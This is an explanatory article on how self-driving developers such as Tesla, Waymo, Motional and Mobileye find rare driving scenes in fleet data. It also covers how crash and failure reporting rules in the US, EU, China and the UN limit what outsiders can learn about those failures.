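By the time of Karpathy's 2021 talk, Tesla's engineers had written 221 triggers by hand and were running them on a fleet of about a million cars. Tesla had just removed radar from its new cars and needed a perception system that worked with cameras alone. Its engineers built the training set by repeating six steps:

1. Run the current model on customers' cars in shadow mode.
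2. Observe its predictions.
3. Adjust the triggers that collect new training data.
4. Turn wrong predictions into tests for later versions.
5. Add similar examples to the training set.
6. Retrain the model.

Tesla went through this loop seven times before the first release. Human annotators did part of the labelling, helped by the radar in older cars and by neural networks too slow to run in a car. The finished dataset contained six billion labelled objects.

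Tesla was extremely selective about the clips it collected. One million ten-second clips total about 2,800 hours, less than 0.3% of what a million cars would record in one day if each recorded for an hour.

The method depended on engineers thinking of the right scenes. Dynamically Typed suggested a 222nd trigger for a moving truck carrying switched-off traffic lights, a scene few people would have anticipated.

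### What Tesla has said since

Tesla has since replaced that system with an end-to-end model. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), who leads Tesla's AI team, said the company's cars now select data using explicit triggers, small neural networks that look for specific scenarios, and constant comparison of the model's predictions with what happened. All three methods fit the 2021 approach. He gave no figures for how many clips each method yields or how many of those clips are useful.

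Elluswamy said the supply was 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store. Tesla had delivered more than 8 million vehicles by then, so 500 years averages about half an hour per vehicle. The rare scenes he showed came from people driving manually, so a car can collect useful data while its software is not in control. He added that such scenes are hard to stage because a test team would have to reproduce the positions and speeds of all the vehicles.

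Elluswamy (2026) said in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* that Tesla searches its entire fleet for corner cases and keeps adding to a database of long-tail situations, which it uses to evaluate new models. In one case, a driver took over because the car had come too close to someone walking a dog at night. Tesla later replayed the scene in simulation with newer software, and the car left more room. Saved takeovers can therefore be used to test new software as well as to train it.

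In both talks, Elluswamy showed a Tesla slowing when a car ahead began to spin, before that car hit a barrier and bounced back into the lane. He credits this early reaction to the large number of corner cases in training. One selected clip isn't enough to show this, because a model trained without those cases might also have braked. In the 2026 talk, he also said that Tesla's first release in China used no Chinese data and still coped with difficult roads. If so, a developer may not need to collect rare cases in every country where it operates.

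### Why most uploads are false alarms

Suppose an event appears in one clip out of 10 million. The million cars from the earlier example record 360 million clips a day, so they capture the event 36 times a day. If the trigger detects all 36 and fires wrongly on just one ordinary clip in 10,000, it also uploads about 36,000 false alarms a day.

If $p$ is the share of clips that contain the event, $r$ the share of those that the trigger catches, and $f$ the share of ordinary clips that set it off by mistake, the share of uploads that contain the event is

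$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}\approx\frac{10^{-7}}{10^{-7}+10^{-4}}\approx 0.001$$

The trigger wrongly selects 0.01% of ordinary clips, yet only about one upload in 1,000 is useful. At 1.5 gigabytes a clip, the cars upload 54 terabytes a day, of which only 54 gigabytes show the event.

To make half the uploads useful, engineers would have to reduce false alarms to one in 10 million clips. A stricter trigger would usually miss some of the real events too. It is often easier to accept the false alarms and check the uploads with a second model that is too large to run in the car. If that model wrongly keeps one false alarm in 1,000, about 36 remain alongside the 36 real clips. This works only if the larger model does not repeat the trigger's mistakes.

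Examples of the fallen rider are much harder to collect. At 30 miles an hour, the million cars cover 30 million miles a day. If they pass a fallen rider once in 100 million miles, the made-up rate used earlier, that is one about every three days, and the same trigger uploads roughly 120,000 false alarms for each real case. Collecting 100 examples would take 11 months.

### What supervised and driverless fleets can see

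Tesla's case for its approach rests on the size of its fleet. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reports Elon Musk's view that safe unsupervised driving at scale may need about 10 billion miles of training data because of the long tail of rare cases. According to the news site Electrek, Musk had earlier indicated 6 billion would be enough. Neither figure has a published derivation.

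Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that requires the human to keep watching. Customers drove about 6 million miles with it in 2021 and 4.25 billion in 2025. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* puts the total at 18 billion miles in late November 2026, about 40% of them in cities. Waymo reports that its driverless cars had driven over 270 million miles by the end of June. The last column below applies the made-up rate of one fallen rider per 100 million miles.

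| Fleet | Miles driven | Fallen riders expected |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla customers, supervised | 18 billion (November 2026) | 180 |
| Waymo, driverless | over 270 million (June 2026) | about 3 |
| Tesla robotaxis, no monitor in the car | over 6 million (November 2026) | 0.06 |

On this measure the supervised fleet has a huge advantage. It also covers more kinds of road, with users in North America, several European countries, South Korea, Australia and parts of China, according to Elluswamy. However, the 18 billion figure measures miles driven, not miles of video. Amar Ujala explains that the counter uses the mileage and driving mode that each car reports when it parks. The total also includes miles driven on much older software.

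In a supervised car, the human driver also intervenes before anyone knows how the situation would have ended. If the driver brakes for the fallen rider two seconds before a collision would have occurred, the recording shows that the driver saw a danger, but not whether the software would have braked half a second later. The recording still contains a correct response that a model can learn to copy.

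When nobody is in the driver's seat, the recording shows what the software did and what followed. Elluswamy describes a case similar to that of the fallen rider, in which cyclists fell into the path of an empty Tesla robotaxi. The car swerved around them and returned to its lane, and its rear camera showed that they were unharmed. A supervising driver might well have grabbed the wheel, leaving Tesla unsure what its software would have done.

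If a driverless car responds badly, the recording contains no better response to copy, so the developer has to create one. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how software called the Critic searches recordings of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains on them and checks the result in simulation. It now has data from far more driverless miles than manually driven ones.

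### Waymo's "false summit"

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls turning a driver-assistance system into a fully autonomous one "a false summit". Waymo argues that a system matures only when it alone is responsible for the driving, because this exposes situations that humans or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". For instance, a supervising driver might tap the accelerator to get a hesitant car through a junction, and the developer would never learn that the car could have blocked the junction for several minutes.

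The post does not name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reads it as a rebuke to the company. Waymo does not say how many failures driverless cars revealed that supervised ones missed. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour its head start, and that Waymo's experience does not settle the debate. Understanding Robots, a site that covers the industry, agrees that a car's performance with safety drivers does not necessarily predict its performance without them. Judging a car's safety from supervised miles therefore calls for caution, but those miles can still supply examples of rare scenes.

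Tesla's driverless mileage has also grown quickly. Its total was 380,000 unsupervised miles in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Dow (2026) reported 1 million in early September, in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and the count passed 6 million on November 24.

Eight days later, Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this figure may include supervised driving. Tesla had just over 1,300 robotaxis, mostly in Texas and Florida. Each would have had to drive nearly 400 miles a day to add 4 million miles in eight days, so the two totals probably count different things. The growth shows that Tesla trusts its software with more driverless trips, but judging whether that trust is justified requires crash rates.

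Developers would benefit from having both kinds of fleet, because driverless cars can expose a failure and customer cars can then collect enough examples to correct it. Waymo may struggle to collect enough examples. Understanding Robots puts Waymo's fleet at around 4,000 vehicles, and Electrek implies that they drive about 380,000 miles a day. At the made-up rate, they would pass a fallen rider only about once every nine months.

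### How collection fails

The most dangerous errors can be the hardest to collect. If the model fails to detect a rider lying in the road, it produces no uncertain detection that could trigger collection. A trigger can catch such an error only by using other information, such as lidar points or a human's braking. Mobileye gives undetected hazards as an example of a recurring failure, and suspects that the model gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road.

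Waymo says it uses the Critic so that the driving software does not evaluate itself. But according to Waymo's 2025 account, both derive from the same large model. If that model has never learned to recognize a person lying on a road, both may fail on the same scene. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local residents, which does not depend on the model but covers only what people notice and report.

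Developers can look for errors that no trigger catches by uploading a few clips at random. If the million cars send one clip in 100,000, engineers receive 3,600 a day and can estimate how often the triggers miss common mistakes. But they would wait more than seven years, on average, for one example of the event that occurs 36 times a day.

Takeovers depend on an attentive driver. If the car passes within inches of the rider while the driver is looking at a phone, nobody takes over and the computer overwrites the recording. This problem could get worse as the software improves. Elluswamy says a car can drive safely for a year and then have one issue that might stop a whole program, and few drivers will watch closely for that long.

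Triggers can also stop working when the model or the sensors change. A rule that compares radar with camera data cannot run on a Tesla without radar. A rule that detects a flickering box around a pedestrian needs a model that outputs boxes, and Elluswamy says Tesla's current model drives without an explicit perception step. Engineers can still prompt it to report objects and road boundaries, so they may have been able to adapt some older triggers. Engineers also need to reset uncertainty limits, because an uncertainty of 0.5 bits may be unusual for one model and routine for the next. They can replay stored failures through each new model to see which triggers still fire, but this tests the triggers only on the kinds of failure they have already caught.

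## Who can obtain and use the data

When a trigger fires, the clip goes to one company. Anyone else who wants to know how that company's cars treat a fallen rider depends on what the company publishes or what the law obliges it to report. The figure they need is a simple fraction:

$$\text{failure rate in a scenario class}=\frac{\text{failures}}{\text{encounters}}$$

Official reports cover some failures but almost none of the encounters that cars handled safely, so they rarely contain enough to calculate a failure rate. Suppose one operator reports two collisions with fallen riders in a year and another reports none. If the first operator's cars encountered 200 fallen riders, they failed 1% of the time. If the second operator's cars encountered none, its clean record is no evidence that they can avoid fallen riders.

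| Who | What they need | What they can get now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Raw sensor recordings and the model's outputs | Its own, minus whatever the cars overwrite |
| Outside researchers | Labelled rare scenes and the owner's failures in them | Selected scenes, seldom the failures |
| Regulators | Failures, encounters and mileage | Crashes and, in California, mileage |
| The public | Enough to compare companies | Edited crash reports and whatever companies publish |

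### Collecting from customers' cars

Even the developer's access has legal limits. In the EU, video of an identifiable person is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so a company needs a legal basis for using it. The ePrivacy Directive also requires the user's consent to read information stored on a device, unless the user has asked for a service that strictly requires it. Guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities have applied this rule to connected cars since 2021. Training a future model hardly fits the exception, so a developer generally has to ask for consent. If half the owners refuse, the developer can expect to wait twice as long for each rare case.

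The car's owner cannot consent on behalf of people outside it, such as the rider in the road. For their data, a developer will usually rely on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires it to weigh its purpose against their privacy. Blurring faces helps the developer's case. Sending the recordings to a country outside the EU requires a further safeguard, such as standard contract terms approved by the European Commission. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier to rely on legitimate interests when training AI.

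The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives people who own or lease connected products a right to the data that their use generates. They can also have the maker send it to someone else, so a driver could in principle share the recording of a fallen rider with a university. However, the right covers only data that the maker can readily obtain, which excludes frames that the car overwrites without storing, and it doesn't cover conclusions that the maker's software has drawn from the data. Recipients may not use the data to develop a competing product, so a rival carmaker cannot build a training set this way. From September 12, 2026, the Act requires makers to design new products to give users direct access where feasible.

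China has stricter limits on moving data. Under rules in force since October 2021, exterior video that shows faces or number plates counts as "important data". Companies must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. A 2022 notice also treats the collection of road images, coordinates and lidar points as surveying, which foreign-owned companies have to leave to licensed Chinese firms. A foreign developer may therefore be able to train on Chinese recordings inside China but struggle to combine them with recordings from elsewhere. Elluswamy's remark that Tesla's first Chinese release used no Chinese data is consistent with these limits.

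### What researchers can download

The robotaxi developers Waymo and Motional have each released a collection of rare scenes selected from their driving logs. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's collection, and *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (Kannan, 2026) announces Motional's. In *Safety-Critical Learning for Long-Tail Events* (2025), Zimmer, Greer and colleagues recorded real crashes from beside a motorway in Munich.

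| Dataset | Size | Sensors | Terms | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOD-E2E (Waymo) | 4,021 segments of 20 seconds | Eight cameras | Non-commercial, as usual for Waymo's open datasets | City names; the last 8 seconds and the expert ratings of 1,505 test segments |
| nuReasoning (Motional) | 20,000 clips, 105 hours | Video; no sensor list in the announcement | None stated in the announcement | At first, all but an initial part; Motional planned the full release for August 2026 |
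| TUM Traffic Accident | Ten crash sequences, 48,144 labelled frames | Four roadside cameras, plus lidar | Open to academia and industry | Nothing stated |

Xu and colleagues give the length of Waymo's dataset as about 12 hours, although 4,021 segments of 20 seconds would total about 22 hours. Waymo withheld the test ratings for a public competition, which also stops entrants from training on them. It replaced city names with letters for confidentiality, making it harder to tell whether a model's failures come from one city's roads.

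Researchers can use either company's clips to test their own models on rare scenes, but not to check the company's cars. Motional's clips show human driving, not its software's. Waymo's include some autonomous driving, but the labels give the type of scene and experts' ratings of possible paths, not the moments when Waymo's software failed. The companies also define the long tail differently. Motional kept about 1% of 10,000 hours of driving, whereas Waymo's scenes make up less than 0.03% of its driving, so a model that scores well on one dataset may not score well on the other.

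The Munich cameras recorded all passing traffic, including cars that had no trouble. Zimmer and colleagues counted 831,969 vehicles in 128 days of recordings, and their software found 3,748 vehicles standing in a driving lane and 120 breakdowns. Cities and road operators could count encounters this way without any carmaker's permission. But one part of the software recognises only rear-end collisions. Ten crashes seen from the roadside are also poor training data for a car that has to recognise a rider from the front.

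### Federal crash reports

US companies have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA since 2021. The current terms are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect on June 16, 2025. A company must report if its driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. It has five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle striking a "vulnerable road user", a category that includes motorcyclists. For self-driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs a tow, and companies must report lesser crashes, such as those with more than $1,000 of damage, monthly. Penalties for failing to report can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

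A car can be involved in a crash without hitting anything. For example, if a robotaxi swerves around a fallen rider and someone alleges that the swerve caused another car to hit the rider, the company must report the crash.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, agency staff often didn't follow up until several days later, and most companies contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. The agency expects the changes to cut paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. It has asked to extend its approval to collect the reports by three years, and the order runs until April 2028.

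The amendment also exempted some crashes from reporting. Consumer Reports objected that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash whose only listed consequence is a tow. If a customer's supervised car hits a mattress it failed to detect on the highway and needs towing, NHTSA may never learn of the crash, as long as no airbag opened and nobody went to hospital. The missing reports would be useful because unusual debris is a typical corner case.

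NHTSA warns on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. The agency therefore publishes crash counts without rates. Counts for driver-assistance systems also depend on how much data the cars transmit. A carmaker with good telemetry learns of a crash almost at once, while another may learn of it only if the owner complains, so the carmaker with better telemetry can look more dangerous.

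Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written account of what happened. An outsider who wants to check a fix needs all three. The account shows whether the crash involved a fallen rider, the version shows whether the crash came before or after the fix, and the operating-limits field shows whether the developer had claimed the car could handle the situation. NHTSA still receives the fields and can deny the request, but the public does not see them while NHTSA is deciding.

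### California's reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for self-driving cars, so it can demand data that NHTSA does not. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules on April 28, some of which took effect later that year. Companies must now report miles travelled, system failures, hard braking and immobilizations, in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs manual intervention.

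California's new rules end the state's disengagement reports, in which companies had to list every time a test car left autonomous mode. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) argues that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with serious ones. Companies had pushed for the change, and they now have to report a test driver's takeover only if the driver took over because of a "malfunction or degradation" that keeps the system from driving reliably.

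The new definition may leave out the most useful cases, although companies could look better in the old reports by discouraging takeovers, and comparing companies by those reports was unwise. A camera failure that leads the test driver to take over is plainly a malfunction, but if every part works as designed and the model confidently classes a fallen rider as debris, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The table shows how the federal and Californian rules apply to a self-driving car that encounters a fallen rider.

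| What happens | Federal report | California report |
|---|---|---|
| The car hits the rider | Within five days | Collision |
| The car brakes hard and stops in time | None | Hard braking, if the car brakes sharply enough |
| A driverless car stops and cannot continue by itself | None | Immobilization |
| A test driver takes over after a camera fails | None | System failure |
| A test driver takes over because the model sees debris | None | Depends on what counts as a malfunction |
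| The car passes safely | None | None, apart from the miles |

The last row shows the main gap in both systems. California's mileage figures make it possible to calculate crashes per mile, but nobody has to report how many fallen riders the cars passed without trouble. The test miles required for a permit don't help much either. A company must drive 50,000 miles in a light vehicle at each stage of testing. At the made-up rate used earlier, a car driving that far has a 1 in 2,000 chance of meeting a fallen rider.

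According to Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, the California DMV can send notices that require a company to provide more information about risky behaviour. The DMV's deployment rules also require cars to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before any collision, and companies must preserve it for three years. That is long enough to show how the model interpreted the rider just before impact, but the requirement covers only collisions.

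If the DMV restricts a company's permit, for example by limiting its fleet, hours or area, the company must submit data describing how it has dealt with the problem to have the restriction lifted. This is the closest the rules come to requiring proof of a fix, but they set no minimum number of test scenes and no maximum failure rate. A company applying for a permit must describe the evidence for its safety but need not submit all of it, because the DMV accepted that the full evidence could be highly technical and very long. The DMV may bring in outside experts, but they would work largely from the company's description unless the DMV asked for more.

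### Recalls and workplace injuries

A company that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the remedy, the number of vehicles affected and the events that led to the discovery. California now requires a copy on the same day. Recall filings are useful because they are public and describe a specific failure, such as Waymo's on flooded streets. They don't have to include the recordings, the number of times cars handled the situation correctly, or the tests that convinced the company its remedy works.

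Injury records for test drivers are another partial source of data. Engadget describes a TechCrunch investigation that used data from OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, to identify dozens of injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that did not exist. Such braking can give a driver whiplash without the car touching anything, so the federal crash reports would not include the injury. However, OSHA's reporting rules are narrow, and its records cover employees rather than passengers.

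### The UN regulation

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted an international regulation on June 24, 2026. It requires manufacturers to argue in a documented safety case that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to UN News (2026), they must also have an audited safety management system and monitor and report how their vehicles perform after release. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the vehicles must carry data recorders.

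According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the drafts rely more on safety management and reporting from the road than on pass-or-fail tests. This suits rare failures, because no fixed set of tests could include them all. But a regulator's judgement then depends heavily on what the manufacturer chooses to monitor. If a company never counts fallen riders, its reports will probably not mention them unless one of its cars hits someone.

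S&P Global's forecast that the rules would take effect within a month seems too early for the regulation itself. Early 2027 is more likely, because the treaty behind the regulation gives member countries six months to object. The forum also adopted a parallel text for countries outside that treaty, including the US and China. That text has no legal force in those countries until each writes it into its own law, so Waymo's and Tesla's American cars remain under federal and state rules for now.

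### Sharing failures between companies

None of these rules requires a company to share its recordings with competitors. The argument for sharing is that if one company's car hit a fallen rider, the others could test for the same weakness before their own cars hit one. Companies that pooled their recordings would also have examples of rare events sooner. At the made-up rate, ten companies with fleets the size of Waymo's would together pass a fallen rider about every four weeks, compared with every nine months for Waymo alone.

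Companies object to sharing failure data partly because finding, labeling, blurring and storing the clips costs money, and the company with the largest fleet pays the most and gains the least. Sharing rare scenes would also give competitors part of the advantage that Waymo and Tesla claim from their real-world miles. A shared failure can become evidence in court that the company knew about a danger. In the US, a manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that it has one, which gives its lawyers a reason to be careful about what engineers write down and share.

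Recordings are also hard to reuse in a different car, because they show the road from the original car's camera positions, through its lenses and its lidar, if it has one. Another developer's model may handle the same rider differently from a higher viewpoint. Companies can avoid this by instead sharing a description of the scene, with the positions and speeds of everyone in it, which each can rebuild in its own simulator. This works well if the car recognized the rider but chose a bad path. It works less well if the car mistook the rider for debris, because the description leaves out the clothing, light and posture that misled the model. For perception failures, companies would have to share the recordings themselves, which are more expensive to share and harder to reuse.

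The data-sharing schemes tried so far have mostly avoided recordings. In PARTS, a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, members pool lists of which vehicles have which safety features, and an independent organisation matches the lists with police crash reports. PARTS has estimated how well automatic braking works across many makes, but equipment lists give little information about why a particular model failed. Safety Pool, a library that the University of Warwick helped to set up, collects descriptions of test scenarios from different contributors. These descriptions can spread a known scenario quickly, but they have the weakness on perception failures described above.

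Governments have had less success with voluntary openness about self-driving cars. NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme on safety, transparency and evaluation, but withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later, the agency announced ASCEND, a consortium of companies and experts that will gather data for the first federal performance standards. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) puts its funding at $5 million over three years. ASCEND could help define what a car must be able to do, but its stated purpose does not include sharing data about failures among competitors.

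One way around the liability problem is to copy US aviation, where pilots send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the names before publishing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar body for self-driving cars could collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. Companies would need stronger protection than pilots do, because a software defect can affect thousands of vehicles at once, but that protection could not excuse them from recalling those vehicles.

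### What an outside judge would need

Someone outside the company who wanted to check a claim such as "our cars no longer fail on fallen riders" would need access to:

- a written definition of the scenario class, dated before the tests;
- every known encounter with that class before and after the fix, including those the car handled well;
- the miles driven in the same period, broken down by software version and type of road;
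- the search or trigger that found the encounters, with an estimate of how many it missed;
- raw sensor recordings of all the failures and of a random sample of the successes;
- a list of the recordings used in training, so that none of them serve as test scenes;
- any changes to operating limits or remote assistance that could have reduced failures without improving the model;
- the old and new models, or a way to have the company run both on scenes that the judge has chosen.

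## Searching driving logs for rare failures

Even a company with its own recordings cannot count its cars' encounters with fallen riders until it finds them. Triggers save only some of these moments, so developers also search their stored logs, which are far too long to watch in full. Waymo once searched 6.4 million miles of driving to check its methods. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 213,000 hours of recordings, which would take one person about a century to watch full-time.

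### Five ways to search

Software labels the recordings before anyone searches them. It runs after the drive, so it can use models too large for the car and look at later frames to work out what an object was. It produces a list of objects with positions, sizes and speeds, which engineers can search with rules. For example, they might search for any pedestrian less than half a metre tall in the car's lane. That search would miss the fallen rider if the software had labelled the rider as debris.

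Other searches compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a clip, a frame or a single object. Similar content gives similar lists. A common measure of how close two embeddings $a$ and $b$ are is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

An engineer who has one clip of a fallen rider can retrieve the thousand clips with the closest embeddings. Some networks, trained on pictures with captions, give a picture and its description similar embeddings, so an engineer without a clip can type "person lying on the road" instead. The embedding of a whole clip may mostly reflect the street and the weather and contain little information about a small figure on the road. Storing separate embeddings for clips, frames and objects, as Mobileye does, reduces this problem.

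Engineers can also look for clips on which a model is uncertain or on which several models disagree. Finally, they can have a vision-language model grade every clip according to written instructions. This is the most flexible method and usually the most expensive. Waymo's 6.4 million miles would make about 25.6 million 30-second clips. At an assumed one cent a clip, grading them would cost $256,000, and engineers would have to pay again each time they changed the instructions, whereas embeddings can be computed once and reused for every later query.

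| Method | When to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rules over automatic labels | Positions, sizes and speeds describe the scene | Errors in the labels |
| Similarity search | Engineers have an example | Finds more of what they already have |
| Text query | Engineers can describe the scene but have no example | Can overlook small details |
| Model uncertainty | Nobody knows what to look for | Skips confident errors |
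| Vision-language grading | The scene matters because of what happened in it | Cost, and the grader's own mistakes |

### Rare objects and hard objects

A model can be uncertain about an object because its training data included few similar objects, or because the recording shows too little of the object. More training data helps only in the first case. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Waymo method meant to separate the two cases.

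The researchers trained a vehicle detector on a tenth of the training scenes in a public Waymo dataset and treated the rest as unlabelled. They then chose 1,268 objects, about 3% of the remainder, for humans to label. One way of choosing used five detectors that differed only in their random starting values. If detector $j$ gives an object the score $s_j$, their disagreement is the variance

$$v=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\left(s_j-\bar{s}\right)^2$$

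The detectors give conflicting results for a strangely shaped trailer, but also for an ordinary car that is far away and half hidden. To remove cases like the car, Jiang and colleagues discarded objects that were more than 50 metres away or had fewer than about 200 lidar points.

Their other method measures rarity directly. It fits a probability density, $p(x)$, to the detector's internal descriptions of objects, $x$. The rarity score is $-\log p(x)$, so an object with few similar neighbours scores high. To compare the methods, the researchers counted how many of the objects each one chose were vehicles longer than 7 metres, which are uncommon in the data.

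| How the objects were chosen | Large vehicles among them |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without hard objects | 31.9% |

Retraining on the objects from the last method, with automatic labels for everything else, raised the detector's score on large vehicles from about 44 to 57 out of 100. A detector trained on human labels for the whole dataset scored 60. Jiang and colleagues also used the withheld answers to pick objects that the first detector got wrong or was unsure about. This worked no better than picking objects at random, so a developer who simply collects failures may get many that more data cannot correct.

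Large vehicles are a convenient stand-in for rare objects, but a fallen rider is harder to find. Both methods score only objects that a detector has found, so a rider whom every detector misses gets no score. The filter for hard objects could also remove a rider, because a body lying flat at 40 metres may return few lidar points. Some of the objects with the highest rarity scores were simply mislabelled, so people still have to check the results.

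### Waymo's search of 6.4 million miles

Waymo built WOD-E2E, its public collection of rare scenes, by combining rules with a vision-language model and human review. Xu and colleagues sorted driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction, pedestrians, cut-ins and debris, and wrote criteria for each. The criteria for cyclists include a rider losing control nearby, and those for construction include people in uniform directing traffic. The researchers could search for most of these situations using automatic labels for objects, their movements and the map. They used Gemini, Google's vision-language model, to fill a category called "spotlight" with unusual objects that the other criteria might not cover. Human reviewers then removed scenes they considered ordinary.

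Xu and colleagues tested the search on a set of recent logs.

| Stage | Miles remaining | Share of the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Logs searched | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Kept by rules and models | 6,888 | 0.1% |
| Kept by human reviewers | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

These figures show how selective the search is on one set of logs. The 2,070 miles are not the distance covered in the published dataset, whose 4,021 segments last about 22 hours. A car would have to average 93 miles an hour to drive that far in that time.

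Xu and colleagues conclude that the search is highly effective. It saves the reviewers a lot of work, even though they rejected 70% of what it found. But the figures do not show how many rare scenes remain in the 6.38 million miles that the software discarded, and Xu and colleagues give no estimate.

Waymo could estimate how many rare miles its search missed by having reviewers watch a random sample of the discarded miles. If the search had missed as many rare miles as it found, about one discarded mile in 3,100 would be rare. Reviewers who watched 9,300 random miles without finding any could be about 95% confident that the search had missed fewer rare miles than it found. At 30 miles an hour, that would take about 310 hours. Fallen riders are much rarer, so reviewers would learn almost nothing from the same sample about how many of them the search had missed.

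Training on the published scenes slightly raised a simple model's score on Waymo's internal set of rare scenes, from 7.14 to 7.22. A score of 10 means the model chose a path that human raters considered perfect.

### Motional's test of what changed the driving

Unusual objects often don't affect driving. A horse in a field beside the road is rare in city logs, but a car can drive past it normally. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that Motional's collection includes a scene only if something unusual changed what the vehicle did. A scene with a horse would be included if the horse walked onto the road and the driver braked.

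Motional's engineers first filtered the logs and cut them into 30-second clips, which gave more than 100,000 candidates. Gemini then processed one front-camera frame per second of each clip. The engineers prompted it to describe the scene and how the vehicle drove, list unusual elements, and judge whether each had affected the driving. It then graded the clip from 1 to 10.

| Grade | Meaning | Share of the final clips |
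|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Routine driving | None |
| 3–4 | Something unusual, but no real effect on the driving | None |
| 5–6 | A clear response, such as slowing or yielding | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | Elevated risk, such as strong braking or an evasive lane change | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | Imminent collision risk or a highly unusual hazard | 0.4% |

Human experts checked every clip graded 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them. They also marked the moment when the driver had to decide what to do, and each final clip runs from ten seconds before that moment to ten seconds after. Much of the collection shows moderately unusual driving, since only about 80 of the 20,000 clips reached the top grades and 42.8% of the training clips show work zones.

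Motional's reviewers confirmed a far higher share of candidates than Waymo's did, but the two companies asked their reviewers different questions. For example, a lane closure that makes a driver slow down meets Motional's standard but might not meet Waymo's. Motional's candidates also came from logs that engineers had already filtered.

The behaviour test works best on recordings of attentive human drivers, because they react when something matters. It can fail badly when software is driving. If a robotaxi does not detect the fallen rider and passes close by without slowing, the clip gets a low grade because the car's driving did not change. To find such failures, the grader would have to judge whether a careful driver would have reacted.

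Training on the collection improved planning, but the main experiment does not show that choosing rare clips was the reason, because Huang and colleagues trained both versions of their model on the same rare clips. Only one version also received written explanations of the scene, the driver's decision and the alternatives. The explanations raised the planning score from 64.98 to 73.09 out of 100.

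Two other comparisons address the question more directly. A model trained on NAVSIM, a dataset of more ordinary driving, scored 52.63 on Motional's rare scenes, while one trained on Motional's clips without explanations scored 64.98. The NAVSIM recordings also came from different sensors, which may account for part of the gap. In the second comparison, the researchers removed work-zone clips until they made up 20% of the training data. The score of the model trained with explanations fell from 73.09 to 68.12, but removing clips also made the dataset smaller. A cleaner test would train one model on rare clips and another on the same number of random clips from the same logs. All these scores come from open-loop tests, so they do not show whether the car would have handled the scene.

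### How Meteor tests a guess about the cause

Waymo and Motional search for unusual scenes, whether or not a model fails on them, while Mobileye's Meteor starts from a failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe Meteor as an automated data analyst that is built on a vision-language model and works in four steps.

The first step is to guess the cause of the failure. For the detector that underrates partly hidden pedestrians, the guess was that it relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together.

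Next, it writes search queries that should find more failures if the guess is right. In this case it wrote five: missing body parts, a partial pedestrian body, a torso without legs, feet hidden by a car's hood, and a person in draped clothing.

Meteor then runs the queries on Mobileye's archive. A vision-language model has already written a description of about 120 words for each clip, with scores for visibility, rarity and complexity. Meteor can therefore search by text and embeddings and apply filters, such as one for night scenes with a rarity score above 6. It reranks the results and keeps the most informative ones.

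Finally, Meteor runs the detector on these clips. If the loss is significantly higher than average, it accepts the guess and passes the clips on for training.

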